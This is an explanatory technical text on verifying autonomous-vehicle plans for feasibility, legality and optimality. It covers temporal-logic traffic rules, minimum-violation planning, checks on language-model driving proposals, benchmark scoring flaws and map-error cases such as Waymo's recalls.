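In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalise rules for German motorways in four steps. They collect the relevant law from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal commentary. They then restate each rule in precise ordinary language so lawyers can check it. Next, they define predicates, statements that are either true or false at each moment. Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula.

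For safe distance, the restated rule is that the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the distance. The rule needs four predicates:

- *same_lane*: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- *in_front*: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
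- *cut_in*: the other vehicle is in more than one lane, including the car's, and is moving towards the car's lane.
- *safe_distance*: the gap is larger than d = v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + v·t_d.

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, b and b_f are their strongest braking, and t_d is the car's reaction time. The formula is

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_starts ⇒ safe_distance ).

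The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "implies". G means "at every time in the plan", and O[0,3] means "at some time in the last three seconds". A cut-in starts when *cut_in* is true and was false a moment earlier. Logics with operators like G and O are called temporal logics.

### Two responses to a cut-in

Suppose a car is driving at 30 metres per second when another car, at a steady 28, starts to cut in 10 metres ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 for the vehicle ahead. The required distance is therefore 900/20 − 784/21 + 9 ≈ 16.7 metres. Plan A slows the car by 1 m/s² and plan B by 0.5 m/s²:

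| Time since the cut-in started | Exception applies | Plan A: gap | Plan A: required | Plan B: gap | Plan B: required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Yes | 10.0 m | 16.7 m | 10.0 m | 16.7 m |
| 1 s | Yes | 8.5 m | 13.4 m | 8.3 m | 15.0 m |
| 2 s | Yes | 8.0 m | 10.3 m | 7.0 m | 13.4 m |
| 3 s | Yes | 8.5 m | 7.2 m | 6.3 m | 11.8 m |
| 4 s | No | 10.0 m | 4.3 m | 6.0 m | 10.3 m |

Both plans leave too small a gap at first, but the exception allows this for three seconds. After that, plan A passes and plan B fails. Without the exception, the check would reject every plan, however hard the vehicle braked.

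The required distances are short. Four seconds into plan A, the car is driving at 94 km/h and needs a gap of only 4.3 metres, partly because the car ahead is faster. Under the same assumptions, two cars both driving at 20 metres per second need a gap of about 7 metres. The RSS example in the previous section required 43 metres at that speed, and the 8-metre gap that ended in a crash there would be lawful under these assumptions. These distances all come from interpreting the same legal duty, but with different assumed reaction times and braking.

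### By how much a plan keeps or breaks a rule

A true-or-false verdict treats a gap that is 10 centimetres too short the same as one that is 10 metres too short. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces each predicate with a number that is positive when the predicate is true. For *safe_distance*, the number can be the gap minus the required distance. The value for a whole formula is called its robustness, written ρ, and it follows from a few rules:

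ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ)
ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
ρ(φ ∨ ψ) = the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
ρ(G φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) at any time in the plan

The symbol ∨ means "or", and "φ implies ψ" is the same as "¬φ ∨ ψ". If the predicates other than *safe_distance* count as plus or minus infinity in the example, the robustness is infinite while the exception applies, so only the last row of the table matters. Plan A then has a robustness of 10.0 − 4.3 = 5.7 metres, and plan B has 6.0 − 10.3 = −4.3 metres.

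Robustness is harder to interpret when a formula mixes units, because taking the smaller of 5 metres and 2 metres per second is meaningless. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by simulating 1,500 possible short-term movements of the car. If a predicate is true now, its robustness is the share of simulated future states in which it is true. If it is false now, its robustness is minus the share in which it is false.

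Taking the smallest value also hides how long a violation lasts. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give the example of two plans that cross a lane boundary by the same distance. Only one returns to the lane, but both have the same standard robustness. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration.

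### What the map supplies and what needs judgement

A formula needs facts from several places. At a traffic light, the map can supply the stop line and the lanes that the light governs, but the cameras have to supply its colour. The formalised rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, and the junction rules that Lin and colleagues use, divide up like this:

| Rule | From the map | From perception | Needs judgement |
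| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance | Lanes | Gap and speeds | Reaction time, braking, time allowed after a cut-in |
| Stop at a stop sign | Stop line, sign, any traffic light | The car's own position and speed | How long to stop (3 seconds) |
| Give way at a junction | Who has priority, where the paths cross | Other vehicles' positions, speeds and likely turns | What counts as endangering them |
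| Do not impede traffic | Speed limit | Slow vehicles ahead | How slow is too slow (15 m/s below the permitted speed) |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | Lanes | Vehicles ahead | What is abrupt (harder than 2 m/s²) and what is a reason |

Words like "reason" are the hardest to formalise. Suppose a car on an empty motorway brakes at 3 m/s² because a deer is standing beside the road. The car violates the formalised braking rule, which accepts only vehicles ahead in the same lane as a reason to brake that hard. A human judge would probably accept the deer. Engineers could add deer to the formula, but there will always be other good reasons that they did not list.

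### How much law has been formalised

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised nine traffic rules. Four are general: keep a safe distance, don't brake unnecessarily, obey speed limits and don't impede traffic. The other five apply to motorways and cover stopping, overtaking on the right, reversing and U-turns, leaving an emergency lane in congestion, and making room for vehicles that join from a ramp. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report that Maierhofer's team later added rules for urban junctions. They also describe encoding an entire traffic code as arduous and note that researchers often start with a small part of it.

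Rizaldi covered fewer rules but proved more about them, formalising safe distance and the overtaking rules of the StVO, the German road traffic regulations, in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. One paragraph of the StVO includes several duties for an overtaking driver: not to endanger vehicles behind, to leave enough room at the side, to return to the right lane as soon as possible, and not to obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. To check whether a car meets these duties, a program has to calculate which lane the car is in, and a mistake in that calculation could make every later result wrong.

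Rizaldi therefore proved the calculation correct. Given a rectangle for the car and the boundary lines of the lanes, the function returns the lane that contains the car, the boundaries the car touches, or "outside". Much of the proof is about whether two line segments cross, including awkward cases such as overlapping parallel segments. To prevent rounding errors, the software replaces each real number with an interval that contains it. The proof requires a lane's boundaries to always advance in one direction, so a lane with a right-angle bend has to be split into pieces.

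These proofs establish that the program applies its definitions correctly. They can't establish that the definitions match the law.

### Human drivers and the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of their nine rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Only 36.56% of the vehicles kept all eight:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
| --- | --- |
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
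| Speed limit | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No overtaking on the right | 99.17% |
| No impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| Stopping, reversing and U-turns, emergency lane | 100% each |

The perfect scores are uninformative because the recordings contained no situations that test those rules. The low score for safe distance is more striking, because the assumed reaction time of only 0.3 seconds reduces the distance a driver must keep. Each recording lasted only several seconds, so the share of drivers who keep every rule for a whole journey is probably even lower.

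The results are a problem for learned planners because a network trained to imitate these drivers also learns from their violations. Some benchmarks excuse a violation if the human driver in the recording also committed it. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) counts informal and cultural expectations of reasonable driving among the rules of the road, which is an argument for some leniency. But a checker that accepts whatever most drivers do doesn't test whether a plan is lawful.

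### Passing a stopped lorry

Rules can also conflict with each other or with the purpose of the trip. Suppose a lorry has broken down in a narrow street, and the only way past it crosses a solid line. A checker that treats every rule as a strict constraint rejects every plan that passes the lorry. The car can lawfully wait behind it, perhaps for hours.

Engineers could write an exception for broken-down vehicles into the formula, but Halder and colleagues argue that listing every such combination in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. Engineers could also give each rule a weight and add up the violations, but suitable weights vary from one scene to the next. Many researchers rank the rules instead. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of placing clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane. A minimum-violation planner uses such a ranking to choose the least bad trajectory.

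Halder and colleagues illustrate their version with a car behind a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Each plan gets a whole-number cost for each rule, and zero means that it keeps the rule:

| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
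| Pass without fully returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, get farthest and stay out | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in lane and hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner compares collision costs first and uses lower-priority rules only to break ties. To do this with a single number, it multiplies the collision cost by 32 and the progress cost by 4, then adds the lane cost. In this example, the progress cost is at most 6 and the lane cost at most 3, so together they contribute at most 27 and cannot outweigh a collision.

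Rounding the costs to whole numbers also matters. With exact values, a plan with costs of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with costs of 3.006 and 2, because the tiny difference on the higher-priority rule would decide the comparison.

The team tested the planner with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. That method turns the best result for each higher rule into a strict constraint on the next step, and its randomly sampled plans often failed to meet all these constraints. These failures therefore result from the search method and do not show that traffic rules conflict in half of all scenes.

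Whether the car waits behind the lorry or passes it depends on how the rules are ranked. The list of twelve rules puts staying in lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so a car following it would wait. In the three-rule example, the car passes. Someone has to decide which ranking suits the law without help from the mathematics.

The planner also predicts that other vehicles will keep a constant speed, so a collision cost of zero is much weaker than the set-based guarantee described earlier. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated verifier approve any deliberate violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car should use a fail-safe manoeuvre.

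### Repairing a plan that breaks a rule

A plan often breaks a rule only near its end, and a small change would make it lawful. Lin and colleagues keep the early part of such a plan and replace the rest. Their software first finds when the plan breaks the rule. It then tries simple manoeuvres, such as full braking or full steering, to find the latest moment at which the car could leave the plan and still comply.

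A logic solver selects which part of the formula to change. For example, a car can obey the rule "if you cross the stop line, you must have stopped first" either by stopping for long enough or by not crossing the line. The software computes the states the car could reach under the selected option and searches them for a smooth trajectory. It returns the trajectory only if the trajectory passes a final rule check.

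In one recorded scene, the original plan would have crossed a stop line after 3 seconds without stopping. The solver's first solution required changing a condition about the past, which no manoeuvre can do. Its second required keeping the stop line ahead of the car. The repaired plan follows the original for 2.4 seconds and then brakes to a stop before the line. Changing a plan as late as possible keeps most of it, but can require hard braking.

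The team compared repair with two planners that start again from scratch, one based on mathematical optimisation and one on sampling. The times come from one scene per rule, and the success rates from 150 recorded scenes:

| | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at a junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time: repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Time: optimisation | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
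| Time: sampling | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success: repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Success: optimisation | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Success: sampling | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repair was much faster in most cases, but its higher success rate is partly due to how the team set up the comparison. At junctions, the optimisation planner used an enlarged version of the area where the vehicles' paths cross, which often left it with no solution. Repair failed in a quarter of the priority cases. When repair fails, the car needs a minimum-violation plan or a fail-safe trajectory.

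### Checking the proposals of a language model

*SanDRA*, introduced in the previous section, checks a language model's driving decisions. The model receives a written description of the scene and returns three proposals, ranked from best to worst. Each proposal pairs a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right). The software translates the pair into temporal logic and adds three of the German rules: safe distance, no unnecessary braking and the speed limit.

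It then computes the states that the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding other vehicles. If this set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, no trajectory can carry out the proposal, and the software tries the next one. If all three proposals fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

The computed set is larger than the exact one, so an empty set proves that a proposal is impossible, but a non-empty set may still contain no safe trajectory. A planner still has to search the set for one.

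In one test scene, the rules conflicted. A car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster", and the model (GPT-4o) proposed accelerating into the right lane, moving right at the same speed, or slowing down in lane. The first two would have led to a collision. The third was safe but unlawful, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car made a fail-safe stop.

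*No More Traffic Tickets*, by Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, argues that a vehicle's compliance can be fully controlled unless other road users break the rules. This scene is consistent with that claim because the car started out too fast, but it shows that the claim depends on the vehicle obeying the law at the start.

In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three proposals was safe 99.8% of the time. However, this test used the other vehicles' recorded movements as predictions. It also left out the traffic rules, because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

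A second test used a motorway simulator with three levels of difficulty and 30 runs at each. It compared *SanDRA* with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. The ranges below cover the three levels, and *SanDRA* uses set-based predictions:

| | DiLu | *SanDRA* without traffic rules | *SanDRA* with traffic rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs without a collision | 53–93% | 100% | 100% |
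| Steps out of 30 with no collision or violation | 8.0–12.3 | 13.1–16.5 | 20.2–20.9 |
| Steps in fail-safe mode | None available | 4–8% | 26–27% |
| Distance driven in completed runs | 95–117 m | 86–114 m | 70–86 m |

Enforcing the rules made the car more lawful but slower, and it still broke a rule in almost a third of the steps. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake for the first steps. Compliance would probably slow the car less if it started at a lawful distance.

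Checking took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to respond. Even checking all twelve combinations of actions was faster than querying GPT-4o, so the model is useful for choosing among safe actions but does not save time in finding them.

### The objection that law is open to interpretation

Maierhofer and colleagues acknowledge that traffic rules are usually imprecise so that courts can judge cases when evidence is missing. Vague words also let a judge consider facts that nobody foresaw, like the deer beside the motorway. A lawyer might therefore object that no formula can replace a traffic law. A formula fixes one interpretation in advance, so a pass means that the plan complies with the engineers' reading of the law, which a court may reject.

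Every automated car acts on some interpretation of traffic law. In a learned planner, nobody can point to the number that stands for "sufficient distance", but if a formula uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a regulator can see that number and object that it is too short. Maierhofer and colleagues publish their rules online and ask lawyers and developers to contribute their own. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* suggests that formal rules might also support case law.

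This reply depends on people understanding the formulas, and Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL. Lawyers are more likely to dispute the plain-language version than the formula. They then have to trust that the two mean the same thing, which a proof assistant such as Isabelle cannot check.

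## Why optimality needs a different kind of check

Feasibility, safety and legality are properties of one trajectory under stated assumptions, but optimality also depends on every trajectory the planner could have chosen instead. Gammell and Strub (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods*, write Σ_feasible for the set of paths that lead from start to goal through free space and that the robot can follow. Let c(σ) be the cost of a path σ, for example its length. The path is optimal if

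c(σ) ≤ c(σ′) for every path σ′ in Σ_feasible.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 50 metres away across a yard. A wall halfway there blocks the straight line, and its nearer end is 7.1 metres to the left of that line. If the robot is small enough to treat as a point, the shortest route goes round that end and is 2 × √(25² + 7.1²) ≈ 52 metres long. Then somebody opens a gate in the wall on the straight line. The shortest route is now 50 metres, so the plan to go round the wall is no longer optimal. Neither the plan nor the ground along it has changed, so every test of its clearance, curvature or legality gives the same result as before.

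Disproving optimality is easy, because one cheaper path is enough. Proving it takes an argument about all the other paths.

### What a lower bound proves

A checker can still confirm that a path is close to optimal if it has a lower bound, a number L with a proof that no path in Σ_feasible costs less. If c* is the unknown cost of the best path, then L ≤ c* ≤ c(σ), and therefore

c(σ)/c* − 1 ≤ c(σ)/L − 1.

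In the yard, no path can be shorter than the straight line, so L is 50 metres. The checker can therefore tell that the 52-metre path is at most 52/50 − 1 = 4% too long without finding the best route. The path really is 4% too long if the gate is open, but if the gate is shut, the path is optimal and the 4% arises only because L is less than the length of the shortest route.

The proof is essential because even if ten planners search the yard and the shortest path they find is 52 metres, a shorter one may exist.

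The robot-arm planner of Xie and Alanwar returns a bound of this kind with each path. It compares the path's length, measured in joint angles, with the straight-line distance between the first and last configurations. For the 15 paths it certified as collision-free, the median gap was 7.1%. One path matched its bound exactly, which proves it was optimal.

The bound holds even if the planner's model wrongly marks part of a shelf as free, because removing the paths that hit the shelf cannot lower the minimum cost.

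### Where lower bounds come from

Many bounds come from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. Every path that was allowed before is still allowed, and there may be new ones, so the lowest cost cannot rise. The straight-line bound comes from removing every obstacle.

*Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) uses a tighter relaxation. The method links overlapping convex regions of free space, like those used for robot arms, into a graph of convex sets. A real path either uses a link or doesn't, and these yes-or-no choices make the problem hard. The relaxation allows fractions, as if half the robot could pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right. The relaxed problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the global one, so standard software can solve it reliably. Its minimum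 value is the bound. To get a real path, the method treats the fractions as probabilities, draws several routes through the graph and keeps the one with the lowest value.

In a small two-dimensional example, the lower bound was 10.77 and the path's length was 10.96, so the path was less than 2% longer than the shortest possible one. A slower, exact solver then showed that it was optimal. The team also planned quadrotor flights through 100 randomly generated buildings. The method certified 68 of the plans as within 4% of the optimum, although 95 were actually within 1%. In the worst case, it certified a plan only as within 27.1% of the optimum, when the plan was actually 2.3% above it.

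These bounds apply only to paths that stay inside the regions. The regions filled the quadrotor's free space exactly. For a robot arm, they usually leave gaps, and a better path might run through one.

Bounds can be much looser than this. *Pruning the Augmented Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) bounds the cost of tours that visit several regions. In 100 test problems with tours already certified as optimal, the gap averaged 10.5% and reached 29%, so a large gap means "undecided" rather than "fail".

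A vehicle's top speed also sets a lower bound on its travel time. A vehicle 50 metres from its goal with a top speed of 10 metres per second needs at least five seconds, whatever route it takes. *Featurized Occupation Measures for Structured Global Search in Numerical Optimal Control* (2026) extends this reasoning to a cost that builds up with steering effort and distance from the goal.

Duality replaces a constraint with a price for breaking it. Suppose that swinging out by x metres to pass a pillar costs x², and the robot must swing out by at least 3 metres. With a price of p per metre of shortfall, the cost becomes

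x² + p(3 − x),

and x can now take any value. For a plan that keeps the constraint, the added term is zero or negative. The lowest priced cost, which works out as 3p − p²/4, is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every permitted plan. A price of 4 gives a bound of 8, and a price of 6 gives 9. Swinging out by exactly 3 metres costs 9, so the second price proves that plan optimal. A checker can confirm this by redoing the minimisation with p = 6, however the planner found the price.

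*A complete analytical characterization of optimal collision-free motion for two robots* (Kamm, Terpin and D'Andrea, 2026) applies the same idea to two robots that start and end at rest and must keep a minimum distance apart. The goal is to minimize squared acceleration, added up over the motion. The paper puts a weight on the distance requirement that varies over time and is zero whenever the robots are farther apart than the minimum. With this weight, it derives an exact formula for how much more total squared acceleration any other permitted motion would have than the proposed one. If the closest encounters meet a certain geometric condition, this difference is never negative, so the proposed motion is optimal even compared with passing on the other side.

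Ordinary optimality conditions are weaker, because they compare a motion only with small variations of itself. Passing on the left and passing on the right can both satisfy them, even if one is much worse. Kamm and colleagues' result applies to two robots with no limit on acceleration, a far simpler case than a car in traffic.

### Asymptotic optimality

Many robots plan by sampling: the software tries random configurations and connects those that it can link without a collision. Some of these planners are "asymptotically optimal", a term that Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, define as a property of an algorithm. If c_n is the cost of the best path found after n samples, the usual version of the property is that

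c_n → c* as n → ∞, with probability 1.

According to Gammell and Strub, the widely used planner RRT has zero probability of converging to the optimum, even with infinitely many samples. A variant called RRT*, which considers more connections, converges with probability 1.

Asymptotic optimality describes a planner's behavior as the number of samples goes to infinity, so no finite number of early samples affects it. A planner that returned absurd detours for its first million samples and then switched to RRT* would still be asymptotically optimal. But a real robot has to stop sampling and move. Karaman and Frazzoli conclude that, apart from trivial problems, no sampling-based planner reaches the optimum in a finite number of iterations. So using an asymptotically optimal planner doesn't limit how much longer than the optimum a path might be.

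### Progress compared with PDM-Closed

Driving benchmarks generally replace the proven bound with a reference planner. In *NAVSIM*, the ego progress score depends on the distance d that the car gains along its route and the distance d_ref that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed gains in the same scene:

ego progress = d / d_ref, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed. It works as follows:

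1. It searches the lane map for a route and extracts the centre line.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current velocity.
3. It generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centre line and a metre to either side.
4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate with a tracking controller and the kinematic bicycle model.
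5. It scores the results for safety, progress and comfort and picks the best. If even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The speed of each candidate follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the desired gap, a the maximum acceleration and δ a tuning constant. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. As the gap closes towards s*, the last term reduces the acceleration to zero and then makes the car brake.

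PDM-Closed's progress is closer to a lower bound on the best safe progress than to the approximate safe upper bound the NAVSIM paper describes. If one safe plan gains 12 metres, the best safe plan gains at least 12, and possibly far more. PDM-Closed considers only 15 candidates and never changes lanes, so it can easily miss a better plan.

Suppose a bus is moving at 3 metres per second and the next lane is free. PDM-Closed, the reference planner, stays behind the bus and gains 12 metres in four seconds. A plan that gains 9 metres scores 0.75 for progress, and one that gains 12 scores 1. Because the score is clipped at 1, a plan that gains 30 metres also scores 1, whether it changes lanes safely or breaks the speed limit. Clipping removes the reward for driving ever faster, but it also means the score can't identify the best plan among those that match or exceed the reference.

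Such ties are common. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined one learned planner's candidate plans in 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of them, several candidates tied for the highest NAVSIM score even though their headings wobbled by different amounts.

A low progress score can be misleading too. The human drivers in NAVSIM's main test set averaged only 87.5 out of 100 for progress, although they caused no collisions and never left the road. Some may have slowed for reasons the benchmark does not model. Even so, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) kept progress as one of the two most heavily weighted parts of the average in NAVSIM v2, and *MORE* (2026) still defines it relative to PDM-Closed.

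### Optimal for which cost?

Even a proof of optimality applies only to the chosen cost function. In the two-dimensional example of Marcucci and colleagues, the shortest path passes above the central obstacle and the fastest passes below it. The fastest path is longer but allows more diagonal movement, which is faster because the speed limit applies separately to horizontal and vertical movement.

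Driving scores combine several goals, so their weights matter. NAVSIM weights progress, time to collision and comfort 5, 5 and 2. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, a system that chooses between the plans of a rule-based and a learned planner, use 5, 7 and 2. Here are two invented plans that pass all other tests:

| | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Average with weights 5, 5, 2 | Average with weights 5, 7, 2 |
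| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Plan B | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Plan A ranks higher with the first set of weights, and plan B ranks higher with the second. Changing the weights does not always change the ranking. For example, the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge would have kept their places with equal weights.

Anything missing from the cost function has no effect on a plan's score. For example, the original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical in everything the score measures, but one plan in each pair drove against the traffic direction for an average of 8.8 metres. The scores within each pair differed by an average of about 0.00002.

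### The plan to stand still

A plan to stay put usually passes a basic collision check because a stationary car hits nothing. NAVSIM also ignores some collisions that happen while the car is standing still. A car that sits in a clear lane for no reason gets no NAVSIM points for progress, but it can still get 7 of the 12 total points from time to collision and comfort.

Standing still can also be dangerous. A car that stops on a level crossing may avoid a collision for the four seconds its plan covers but still be there when a train arrives. Stopping unnecessarily on a motorway is also illegal in many countries.

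Evaluators can set a minimum for progress, which catches useless plans without solving the optimality problem. "Gain at least 5 metres if the lane is clear" is a rule about one trajectory, so a checker can test it like any other rule. The nuPlan simulator severely penalises too little progress. Le Large and colleagues multiply a plan's score by a factor that shrinks in proportion to progress below 20% of the distance expected at the car's current speed, so a plan that covers 10% loses half its score.

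The minimum for progress needs exceptions because stopping is sometimes the best option. NAVSIM discards low progress scores when PDM-Closed itself gains less than 5 metres, as it might in a queue. In *Mosaic*, if neither planner's proposal passes the collision check, the car makes an emergency stop.

### The four checks compared

If each check is sound, a pass has the following meaning:

| Check | What it needs | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
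| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Timed trajectory, machine model, friction or load | A machine that matches the model can carry out the plan | Whether the real machine and road match the model |
| Safety | Trajectory, footprint, map, positions of others and assumptions about their movement | The machine stays in free space and hits nobody while the assumptions hold | Undetected road users, unexpected behaviour and anything after the plan ends |
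| Legality | Trajectory, lanes, signs and signals, other road users, formal rules | The plan keeps the rules as the engineers wrote them | Rules that nobody has formalised, and how a court would read the law |
| Optimality | Trajectory, cost function, proven lower bound for all alternatives | The plan costs at most a stated percentage more than the best one | Whether the cost function includes everything that matters |

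## When the map is wrong or out of date

A checker compares a trajectory with a map, so whether its verdict holds on the real road depends on how well the map matches the road. Let D_map be the drivable area stored in the map, and let D_world be the area where a car may drive at that moment. To be safe, the car's footprint must stay inside D_world, but the road-compliance test proves only that it stays inside D_map.

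A false pass occurs when the footprint lies inside D_map but partly outside D_world. The car must then touch ground in

D_map \ D_world,

which is everything that the map shows as road but that the car can't or mustn't use. A false fail is the opposite mistake. It requires the footprint to touch D_world \ D_map, the usable road that is missing from the map.

The direction of a map error therefore matters more than its size. If every kerb on the map is 10 centimetres too far into the road, the kerbs cause no false passes, only some false fails in narrow streets. If the kerbs are right on average but half of them are 5 centimetres too far out, false passes are possible all over town. Most kinds of error can cause either mistake:

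| Source of the difference | False pass | False fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey error | The map omits a pole or puts the kerb too far out | The map puts the kerb too far in |
| Localisation error | The car is closer to the kerb than its software estimates | The car is farther from the kerb than its software estimates |
| Lasting change | The city has widened a pavement | The city has removed a traffic island |
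| Temporary closure | Cones close a lane that is open on the map | Cones lead traffic onto the hard shoulder |
| Conditions no map stores | The road is under water | The operator has barred a flood-prone road that is dry today |

### A pole with no road edge

A survey error affects every car that uses the map, at the same place, until someone corrects it. On 21 May 2024, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to The Robot Report, the car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and the poles stood level with the road, not on a kerb.

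Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists the conditions for such a crash. The pole is within the boundaries of the road, and the map has no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception software gives the pole a low "damage score". The pole is in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

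The map error led to the crash only because the perception software also misjudged the pole. But the missing edge alone is enough to produce a false pass in a check against the map. The recall covered 672 vehicles, and the remedy included new software and a new map. The last vehicle received the new map on 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a vehicle safety blog, guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem arose only when it pulled over into an area that looked safe on the map. If so, a company could drive through the alley many times without discovering the map error, because a missing road edge causes a false pass only when the planner proposes a trajectory that crosses it.

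Maps that were accurate when surveyed also go out of date. In the first example, the car had 0.3 metres to spare. If the city then widened the pavement on that street by half a metre, the planned trajectory would still pass a check against the old map, but the car would overhang the pavement by 0.2 metres. If the operator updates its map every 30 days, a change like this is missing from the map for 15 days on average.

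### A margin for position and heading

Even with a perfect map, the car has to work out its position on the map (localisation). A sound check has to allow for errors in that position by widening the car's footprint.

Take the same car, 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, with its front bumper 3.8 metres ahead of the rear axle. Suppose the software knows the position of the midpoint of the rear axle to within 0.2 metres and the heading to within 1 degree. The front corners are the points farthest from that midpoint, at a distance of

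r = √(3.8² + 0.9²) ≈ 3.9 metres.

A heading error of 1 degree moves a corner at this distance by at most about 0.07 metres, according to *ColNav*'s formula. The checker adds the position error and widens the footprint by the total, 0.27 metres, on every side, from 1.8 to 2.34 metres across. The plan still passes, with 0.03 metres left between the widened footprint and the kerb.

With a heading error of 2 degrees, the margin would be 0.34 metres and the plan would fail. Long vehicles also need a larger margin. For a bus whose front bumper is 9 metres ahead of the rear axle, a 1-degree error moves the front corners by 0.16 metres, so the margin is 0.36 metres.

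The margin also causes false fails. The car fits between two bollards 2.3 metres apart with 25 centimetres on each side, but the widened footprint doesn't. If the car's sensors can measure the bollards, the checker can avoid this by using the measured gap and allowing only for sensor error.

This calculation assumes that the error limits always hold and that the car keeps correcting its course. If it drove 40 metres on a heading 1 degree off without correction, it would end up 0.7 metres to one side. If the limits hold 99.9% of the time, a car that drives for 24 hours is outside them for about 86 seconds.

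### Closed lanes on the freeway

Roadworks can close a lane for one night, which is too short for most map updates. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation driving system that could drive on freeways without a human driver, because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these events:

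| Date | Place | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 April 2026 | Phoenix | One vehicle drove past ramp closure signs into a pre-planned construction zone |
| 19 April 2026 | Phoenix | Five more events of the same kind |
| 18 May 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |

Waymo says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The recall shows that a lane marked as open on a map can be closed, but it is not evidence that a map check failed, because Waymo does not blame a map or a check against one. A checker that used only a stored map without the closures would have passed a plan to drive through any of these zones, as long as the car kept to its lane and the speed limit.

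Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and again after those in May. In an amended report of 2 July, Waymo said that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and that every driverless vehicle had new software by 29 June. The software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one.

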